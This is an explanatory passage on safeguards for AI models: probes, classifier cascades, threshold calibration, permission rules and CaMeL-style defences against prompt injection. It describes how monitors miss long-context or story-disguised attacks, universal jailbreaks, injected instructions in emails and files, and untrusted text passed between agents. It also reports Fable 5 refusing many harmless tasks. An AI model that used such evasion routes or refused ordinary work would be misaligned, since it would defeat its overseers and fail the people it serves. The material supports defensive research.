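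Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and tested on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with code. A standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request of 90 tokens determines only 0.01% of the average. This probe missed 99% of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

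Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but can cause false alarms on long harmless prompts. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens would contain at least one 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues' version of this method, MultiMax, uses several scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each. One MultiMax probe caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

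The design they selected for further work is between the two. It slides a window of 10 tokens along the prompt, computes a weighted average in each window and keeps the highest:

score = maxₜ ( Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ ), with j running from t − 9 to t

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is the weight the probe gives it. A short request can fill a whole window, so the rest of the prompt doesn't dilute it, and a single stray token has less influence than under a plain maximum. Anthropic's smoothing over 16 tokens works for much the same reason.

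The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at one similar to MultiMax on its own. The table compares some of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to look for cyberattacks. The weighted error in the last column counts a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

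| Check | Short coding prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Sliding-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
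| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, one variant of the sliding-window probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21%, although they write that it beat every language model they tested. The probes' advantage is that they cost over 10,000 times less. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with an error of 2.38%, but training cost 22 times as much.

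Google's test gives mixed support to Anthropic's argument that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. The sliding-window probe missed twice as many attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash when the attacks were rewritten as stories, but on a set of published jailbreaks the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. Neither kind of check is reliably harder to fool, so combining them looks more sensible than choosing one.

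Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Google's uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends only prompts with scores in between to the language model. The probe alone can therefore block a request. With 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either check alone, and even at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost it did better than Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini, but they also found that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

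### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

In OpenAI's cascade for the three GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, a fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, the message goes to a safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies the response using a detailed list of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two larger models, Sol and Terra, use probes and an older type of classifier to detect the topic, and a flag from either is enough to send the message to the reasoner.

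OpenAI's first stage looks for topics, which are easier to recognise than bad intent. Sending a virology student's every question to the second stage uses some computation, but OpenAI need not refuse the student. Cunningham and colleagues note that their first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. Either approach can miss a disguised request, since a good disguise may hide both the topic and the intent. The safety reasoner's verdicts may also vary between runs, like those of other guards that write out their reasoning.

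GPT-5.6 was also the first OpenAI model family with probes that can pause an answer, which were described earlier for Astra. The user sees a delay instead of the start of a harmful answer. OpenAI uses these probes only for higher-risk cases and trains them separately for Sol and Terra because activation patterns differ between models.

OpenAI measured the share of high-risk activity that the whole cascade caught, using deliberately difficult examples.

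| | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The false negative rate on these examples was therefore about 5% for biology and 19% for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not publish a false positive rate with these figures, so they don't show how much harmless work the system blocked. If the overall cybersecurity figure counts conversations caught at either point, checking the prompt as well as the answer added less than one percentage point, which means the two checks mostly miss the same cases. If their errors were independent, they would together have caught about 95%.

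OpenAI argues that its monitor doesn't need to catch every message, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of turns with the model. If the monitor missed each harmful turn independently with a probability of 19.4%, it would miss five in a row only about once in 3,600 attempts. But the misses aren't independent when one jailbreak works on every turn. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some allowed long agentic tasks such as developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. The testers could see the safety reasoner's thinking and the classifiers' verdicts, which a real attacker couldn't. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

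OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks gives a better idea of how much the checks contribute. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, using the best universal jailbreak from the search, almost the same as without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% using the jailbreak. After OpenAI studied the attack and strengthened the system, Sol solved none, though that last figure applies only to this attack.

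### Broader checks on the newest models

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. They are the same model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 keeps the blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons and adds new ones that detect whole topics: cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers; and the development of frontier AI models. Some of these classifiers check both the user's request and the model's output, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes for biology. When a classifier raises a flag, the request goes to a less capable Claude model.

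Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, so comparing them shows the effect of separate checks unusually clearly. Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Fable 5, whose flagged requests were passed to Opus 4.8, performed about as well as that older model. The checks removed most of the new model's advantage in cybersecurity, presumably for many legitimate security researchers too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, shows that the company kept extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity in September.

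OpenAI kept the GPT-5.6 cascade for GPT-6 Astra and put more work into the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also gave the monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk, so that they can detect abuse spread over several conversations.

Astra's other new check is a monitor that looks for a model exceeding its instructions rather than a user with bad intentions. It examines the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of, for example, transferring sensitive data without permission, and it can pause or end the task. It runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, so the agent doesn't have to wait, but OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, the monitor can send an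 alert but can't pause the conversation, because nothing in the requests links them together.

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from about 1%. The test covered the model and its separate checks together, so we can't tell from it which of them became stricter.

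## Setting the threshold

Whether Astra's extra refusals in SecureBio's test were a good trade depends on how bad it is to refuse a harmless request and how bad it is to answer a harmful one. With a separate check, the operator makes this trade by choosing a threshold for the check's score. If the score is a reliable probability, a simple formula gives the best threshold.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

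Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system blocks the exchange, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the exchange through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is at least as good when

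p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule behind this formula, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected loss. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.001. The system should then block an exchange with a 1% chance of being harmful, because blocking it has an expected loss of 0.99 false alarms and letting it through has an expected loss of 9.99.

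Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm one answer about nerve agents does to society, and the amount depends on the other safeguards. If the model itself would refuse nine in ten of the harmful exchanges that the check misses, a miss does a tenth as much harm on average, and the best threshold rises from 0.001 to about 0.01. If the system sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, a false alarm does less harm and the best threshold falls.

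The formula also applies only to true probabilities, so an operator has to convert the threshold for a guard like LLaDA-Guard, whose score doesn't account for how rare harm is. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a true probability of 0.001 is about ten times the average for all traffic and corresponds to a score of 10/11, or about 0.91. An operator who used 0.001 as the threshold on the guard's own scale would block far too many harmless exchanges.

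### When harm is rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful exchanges and 9,999,000 harmless ones each day. Suppose also that the service uses a check that catches 95% of the harmful ones.

| | False positive rate 0.05% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 50 | 50 |
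| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 5,000 | 99,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 0.9% |

At a false positive rate of 0.05%, about five flags in six are mistaken. At 1%, a human reviewer would have to read 106 flagged exchanges to find each harmful one.

A check can be worth using even if most of its flags are mistaken. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, having no check is as bad as 999,000 false alarms a day. The check with the 1% false-alarm rate reduces this to about 150,000, and the one with the 0.05% rate to about 55,000. But an operator who already has the better check shouldn't lower its threshold so far that its false-alarm rate rises to 1%. That would add 95,000 false alarms a day, and even catching all 50 remaining misses would make up for only 49,950 of them. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, catching ten more harmful exchanges would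 justify the change.

### Fixing the rate on a pool of ordinary traffic

An operator without reliable probabilities can choose a tolerable false positive rate and use a pool of harmless exchanges to find the threshold that produces it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as a quantile of the pool's scores. For a target of 1% and a pool of 10,000 exchanges, the threshold is the score that only 100 of them exceed. The scores need not be probabilities, because the method uses only their order.

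Setting a threshold for a low target rate requires a large pool of exchanges. At a target of 0.05%, only five of 10,000 exchanges should score above the threshold, and the number could easily be anywhere from 1 to 10 by chance. In a pool of a million, about 500 should score above it, with a random error of roughly 10% either way.

The pool also has to resemble the traffic the check will run on. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds for several guard models and probes so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Karne removed duplicates, very long messages and conversations already marked as toxic. Some cleaning is necessary because the pool should be harmless, but it may also remove harmless messages that are odd or crude and likely to trigger a check. A check could then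 flag more than 1% of uncleaned traffic.

Karne then built a second pool in the same way from LMSYS-Chat, another collection of real conversations. The thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat pool flagged between 2.0 and 3.6% of the LMSYS pool. At those rates, the service with 10 million exchanges a day would flag 200,000 to 360,000 harmless exchanges instead of 100,000. More of the LMSYS pool is in English (79%, compared with 46% for WildChat), and 28% of its prompts contain markers where someone removed personal information, but the experiment doesn't show which differences matter.

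Raising the thresholds until the checks flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat lowers the share of WildChat they flag to between 0.2 and 0.5% and makes them miss more harmful requests. The table shows how many of 344 harmful requests each of four checks missed at different settings. Gemma 4 31B, the model the checks were protecting, refused these requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. These requests are unusually hard for the checks to catch, so the figures are not typical miss rates.

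| Check | Flags 0.1% of WildChat | Flags 1% of WildChat | Flags 10% of WildChat | Flags 1% of LMSYS-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 39 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 344 | 245 | 85 | 330 |
| Linear probe | 338 | 270 | 107 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 272 | 330 |

Calibrating on LMSYS-Chat instead of WildChat made WildGuard miss 81 more of the 344 requests. Lowering the threshold helps some checks much more than others. In the table, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 10% reduced WildGuard's misses by more than three quarters but Llama Guard's by only 15%.

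The shift can be much larger if the pool doesn't come from real users. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that reads a model's activations and compares each prompt with stored harmless and malicious examples. They set its threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions written for training models. On harmless prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. The threshold is imprecise because they used only 200 Dolly prompts, but sampling error can't explain a rate of 27%.

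*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a worse case, with a guardrail for AI agents that works by comparing texts. The paper set the threshold so that none of 192 harmless replies triggered an alert. On new kinds of legitimate task, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies (8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (36%) from another. Both rates are well above the true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5% that is consistent with zero alerts in 192. For the first model, the stricter threshold also reduced correct detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

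*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). It relies on a measure of agreement that is high for structured tasks and lower and more variable for open-ended summaries. A threshold that suits mathematics problems may therefore flag many harmless summaries. Yet the average score of triggered requests was well below the harmless scores in all four kinds of task tested, so only the threshold was wrong. The paper recommends recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic rather than training a new detector.

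An operator can notice such a shift without labelling any exchanges. When harm is very rare, nearly all flags are false positives, so the share of traffic the check flags is close to its false positive rate. In the example above with a 1% rate, the check flags 1.01% of traffic. If that share doubles in a week, either the harmless traffic has changed or someone is attacking the system, and reading a sample of the flagged exchanges should show which.

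### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold with a mathematical guarantee about false positives. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies it to classifiers that look for phishing and spam. The paper gives the example of a company that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. At a false positive rate of 1%, human analysts receive about 500 legitimate emails a day, and an increase of half a percentage point adds about 250 more.

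The operator first scores n examples known to be harmless. A new item x with score s(x) then receives a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

The system flags x if p(x) is at most the target rate α. With 2,000 examples and a target of 1%, it flags an email if at most 19 of the examples score at least as high, since (1 + 19) / 2,001 is just under 1%. The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a legitimate email, not the probability that the email is phishing.

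The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new email is legitimate and comes from the same source as the 2,000 examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top 20 is 20 in 2,001. Ties can only make a flag less likely. The guarantee holds for any classifier, however inaccurate, as long as the operator finalizes it before calibrating and recalibrates for each new version.

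The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and future harmless items are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Traffic that drifts over time violates this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average over the pools that the operator might have drawn. With pools of 100 examples, Bista and colleagues found an average false positive rate of 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some pools gave a rate above the 1% target. They recommend at least 1,000 examples. For a target of 0.05%, the operator would need at least 1,999 to flag anything, because the smallest possible p-value with n examples is 1/(n + 1).

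They compared conformal calibration with an ordinary threshold chosen on a validation set. The target was 1% in both cases.

| Classifier | False positives, ordinary threshold | Caught, ordinary threshold | False positives, conformal | Caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for this task | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
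| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Conformal calibration kept the false positive rates of all three classifiers below the 1% target, but GPT-4o then missed almost half of the unwanted emails. This happened because GPT-4o gave only 10 different scores across the test, and when many emails share a score, a threshold must include or exclude all of them. Claude gave 11 different scores, while BERT, a much smaller and older language model, gave 1,176. Raising the target to 5% increased GPT-4o's actual false positive rate from 0.1% to 1.5% and the share of unwanted emails it caught from 56% to 89%.

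Ties probably also explain why Claude's ordinary threshold did so badly. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so a 1% target allowed about 17 false positives. A rate of 4% would have produced about 68, a difference too large to be chance. More likely, the threshold fell on a score that many emails shared, and the software flagged the whole group. An ordinary threshold just above that score might have done as well as the conformal one. Bista and colleagues say that conformal calibration doesn't improve how a classifier ranks emails.

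The guarantee failed when the source of legitimate email changed. After calibration on Enron emails, BERT wrongly flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails in the SpamAssassin collection, twice the target. In theory, the rate can exceed the target by at most the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any set of emails. That limit isn't much use here because the distance is large. A simple classifier could identify which collection an email came from 97.7% of the time.

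### What a false positive rate leaves open

A check that flagged 1% of all traffic at random would satisfy the conformal guarantee and miss 99% of harmful requests. The operator needs harmful examples to estimate the miss rate, and these mostly come from known attacks. Future attackers can choose different attacks, so exchangeability is a much less reasonable assumption for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

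A good overall ranking also doesn't show that a check catches enough jailbreaks at a low false positive rate. Suppose every prompt from one kind of jailbreak scores higher than 95% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 5%. A jailbreak prompt then outscores a random harmless prompt 95% of the time, but a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts catches none of the jailbreaks. Tehabsim and colleagues found similar gaps in real detectors. Recalibrating on prompts from real users brought false positives closer to the target but exposed families of jailbreaks that the detectors mostly missed. Changing the reference examples to catch more of one family could make a detector catch fewer of another. They recommend reporting the share of jailbreaks caught in each family at a stated false positive rate, because an average can hide a family that gets through almost every time.

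### Scores close to the threshold

One remedy for tied scores is to break the ties at random. In Bista and colleagues' experiment, this let GPT-4o catch 80% of unwanted emails instead of 56%, with about 1.1% false positives. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, which would let a sender get some emails through by trying again. Averaging three sampled scores for each email caught 73% with 0.5% false positives. The decisions were more repeatable once the average was fixed, but each email required three calls to the model.

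Scores can also change unintentionally between runs. In an extreme case, Karne found that gpt-oss-safeguard's scores were so concentrated near 1 that the threshold for flagging 1% of WildChat was within 0.00000001 of 1. Numerical noise decided some verdicts, and 17 to 25% of requests changed verdict between runs. Karne therefore took a majority vote over three runs.

Such tiny differences are difficult to store. Standard 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so software that saves the score as a 32-bit probability loses any smaller differences. Saving the difference between the logits instead would keep the scores distinct, but it wouldn't remove the noise in the guard's calculations. That noise matters more when many scores are near the threshold. An operator can measure the effect by scoring the same traffic twice, and may prefer a slightly different threshold with fewer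 scores near it.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this band of requests the safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In cybersecurity, the classifiers are meant to block clearly malicious work such as writing ransomware. They are also meant to block exploit development and penetration testing, which security professionals do every day but could help an attacker. Scanning public systems, or finding vulnerabilities that other available models can already find, is less risky. Anthropic expects to allow many of these less risky requests but still blocks a large fraction of them, and sometimes even ordinary debugging, as part of the margin that lets fewer high-risk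 requests through.

The cost formula produces a similar band. At a threshold of 0.001, the system blocks every request with a probability of harm between 0.001 and 0.5, although each is more likely to be harmless than harmful. Anthropic describes its margin in words and diagrams instead of costs, so outsiders can't check whether the size of the margin is reasonable.

The formula ignores jailbreaks, but the margin also gives some protection against them. Suppose a harmful request normally has a logit of 4 and a disguise lowers it to 0. A threshold of 1 would let the disguised request through, while a threshold of −1 would still block it. A weak jailbreak may then unlock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do much harm. Anthropic says this was true of all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June, though it was assessing its own product.

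A larger margin reduces misses but also blocks more harmless requests. A better classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. For example, suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful requests have the same spread but an average of 3, which rises to 4 after the developer trains a better classifier.

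| | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, threshold 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Original classifier, threshold 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Better classifier, threshold 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 swaps the two error rates. The better classifier has lower rates of both errors because its scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap less.

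In August, Anthropic tried to improve the classifier itself for biology by describing harmless uses in more detail in the classifier's constitution and retraining it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish a miss rate with the announcement, so some of the reduction may come from a smaller margin rather than better discrimination. The company's diagram shows the boundary moving closer to dual-use requests, with a margin still in place.

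### Thresholds that customers choose

A company that makes a homework helper for children and one with a tool for crime novelists will reasonably want different thresholds. Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini models, lets customers set a threshold for each of four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Its *Safety and content filters* explains that the filter gives each response two scores per category, one for the probability that it is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the filter sorts it into one of four levels, from negligible to high.

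| Setting | Levels that the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Off | None |
| Block few | High |
| Block some | Medium and high |
| Block most | Low, medium and high |

The web console's filter uses only the probability score. The programming interface's filter uses both probability and severity by default, and blocks if either reaches the chosen level. For example, a sample response in the documentation has a hate speech probability of 0.11, which is negligible, and a severity of 0.28, which is low. The "block most" setting would allow this response in the console but block it through the programming interface.

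The settings don't correspond to known error rates, so a customer who chooses "block some" still has to test how often it blocks harmless responses in their own product. Some customers can use a setting that returns the scores without blocking anything, and apply their own numerical threshold. Google doesn't change these filters for a model version it has already released, so a silent update shouldn't make a customer's calibration outdated, though the calibration may be wrong for the next version.

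Gemini's adjustable filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's *Safety settings* cites the model's own safety as the reason and advises developers to change the setting only if their application consistently needs it. According to Google Cloud, the filters screen only responses, not prompts. A developer who accepts the defaults therefore relies mainly on Gemini's sampled refusals for the four categories they cover.

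Customers cannot turn off the filters for child sexual abuse material or sensitive personal information. A company can decide how much crude language its users will tolerate, but these two filters mostly protect people who are not its users, so it would have little reason to consider the full harm caused by content the filters miss.

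## Fixed rules and permission checks written in code

Google's filters turn a learned score into a decision, but some checks don't need one. A rule such as "never pay more than $2,000" only compares a number with a limit. Other fixed rules search text for forbidden words, require a certain answer format, allow only listed tools or recipients, or hold an action until a person approves it. Fixed rules need very little computation and give the same verdict for the same input, though that verdict can be wrong.

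### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an AI assistant read the invoices in its inbox and pay them. The assistant can only propose a payment, and ordinary software applies this rule before anything goes to the bank:

```
allow pay(account, amount, invoice_number) if
    account is on the approved list
    and amount <= 2,000
    and total paid this month + amount <= 10,000
    and invoice_number is not in the record of paid invoices
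otherwise hold the payment until a person approves it
```

The finance department keeps the list, the limits and the record where the assistant can't change them. Suppose the assistant has already paid $8,500 this month.

| Proposed payment | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $900 to a new account, after an email saying a supplier has changed banks | Held | The account is not on the list |
| $50,000 to an approved supplier | Held | The amount is over the limit for one payment |
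| $1,800 to an approved supplier | Held | The month's total would be $10,300 |
| $700 for an invoice that the assistant has already paid | Held | The invoice number is in the record |
| $1,200 to a new plumber for an urgent repair | Held | The account is not on the list |
| $1,200 to an approved cleaning company for work it never did | Paid | The payment meets every condition |

Without a person's approval, the assistant can send at most $10,000 a month, and only to approved accounts. These limits hold whatever the assistant writes, even if a jailbreak or a persuasive email has influenced it.

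The guarantee holds only if every payment goes through the rule and the records are correct. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission system for AI agents that logs an action's effect only when the tool reports success. If the bank made a payment but returned an error, the payment would be missing from such a log, and a rule against paying twice would let the assistant send it again.

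The plumber's payment is a false positive, and a person can correct it. The payment to the cleaning company is a harder problem, because the account, amount and invoice number don't show whether the cleaners came. The paying company could also require a manager to sign for the work. Software can check reliably for the signature, but the rule then depends on the manager being honest and careful.

A rule can be exact if the harm depends on something software can check, such as where the money goes, but only approximate if the harm depends on what a text means or whether it is true. For most of the harmful requests in earlier sections, the harm depends on meaning, so a rule such as a list of approved recipients cannot distinguish a toxicology student's question from a poisoner's.

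### Words, patterns and formats

A ban on the word "password" has the same weaknesses as the earlier check for the word "exploit", and it wouldn't stop the assistant from sending an actual password. Pattern matching works better when the forbidden content has a fixed form, which many passwords lack. Payment card numbers, for example, have a limited range of lengths and a last digit calculated from the others, so software can find them fairly reliably.

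*Environment Steering* (2026) has a rule that an agent may not upload files containing secret keys, and a language model checks the files for them. A rule in code can therefore include a model's judgement, along with its errors. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) points out that deterministic rules can't use uncertain judgements like this unless someone picks an ad hoc threshold.

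A required format can limit what a model passes on. Suppose a model reads each invoice and must return one of eight expense categories, and software rejects anything else. Malicious text in the invoice then can't make the model pass on an instruction or an account number. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) put the attacker's remaining influence at no more than log₂ n bits for n allowed values, or three bits for the eight categories. The model can still return the wrong category, and Kravchenko and colleagues warn that a value in the right format may be false.

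Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that applies fixed rules to many features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February, and OpenAI began to offer it to personal accounts in June. It is meant to stop attackers from stealing private data through prompt injection, where they hide instructions in a web page, file or email that the model reads. It turns off agent mode and limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network.

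The restrictions in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode don't depend on recognising an injection, but users lose live browsing even when every page is harmless. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that hidden instructions can still make an answer wrong and that data may leak through connected apps.

### When the rule is to ask a person

Software can hold every payment over $2,000 without error, but a person then has to decide whether to approve it. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

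Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Still, the decline suggests that a company will get better decisions if it rarely asks for approval.

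Users who tire of these requests can write rules that allow some commands automatically, but the rules are often too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow Python or another interpreter, which can run almost any program. The classifier-based mode ignores these broad rules.

### CaMeL and the origin of data

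The invoice rule checks the values in a payment but not where they came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also tracks the origin of each value. It is a defence against prompt injection and treats the user's own request as trusted, so it wouldn't stop a user who asks for something harmful.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay this month's cleaning invoice.

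1. A planning model, which sees the request but not the emails, writes a short Python program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and pays the cleaning company.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the amount, it calls a reading model that sees the email but has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the email keeps the email's label.
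4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call and the labels, and allows or denies it.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the company's bank statements, the planning model never receives it. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this guarantee control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The hidden text can still make the reading model return a false amount, and then only a policy can stop the payment.

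A policy strict enough to block false amounts may also block ordinary work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample rule that forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This rule would block payment of every invoice whose amount the assistant reads from an email. Garby and colleagues' banking agent requires only the recipient to be trusted, and checks that the recipient is allowed to see the other details. It can therefore pay genuine invoices, but also false ones from approved suppliers.

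According to *ConfGuard* (2026), CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Garby and colleagues got lower figures on the 16 banking tasks, which they ran three times each.

| CaMeL on banking tasks | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs without policies | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| Successful runs with policies | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
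| Successful attacks without policies | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks with policies | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

The attack figures include only runs that finished. The policies stopped the few attacks that still worked, but they also nearly halved the number of successful runs. Sixteen tasks are too few to estimate that drop precisely.

In one of the banking tasks, the user told the assistant to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file named, so the file's author could choose the action without adding a step to the program. Garby and colleagues also found cases where CaMeL's interpreter loses track of a value's origin, so a program can leak a secret through a variable labelled as public.

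### Designs since CaMeL

Some companies now use several agents that delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that running CaMeL in each agent doesn't protect the whole system, because one agent can copy untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treats the text as trusted. In their demonstration, text planted in a database made an agent email job applicants' details to an attacker. Their design, multi-CaMeL, sends untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read.

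They tested five models on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks each. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | Harmless tasks done without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

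Averaged over all five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. But for GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by about 21 percentage points and prevented no attacks in this test, because none had succeeded without it. The reason to use it would be to protect against attacks the test didn't include. Fable 5's results are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its task success rate was 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

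Most of the failures in these tests came from planning in advance. An ordinary agent that can't find an invoice may look in another folder, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already includes that step. Strict rules did not cause the failures, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the tests without any policies.

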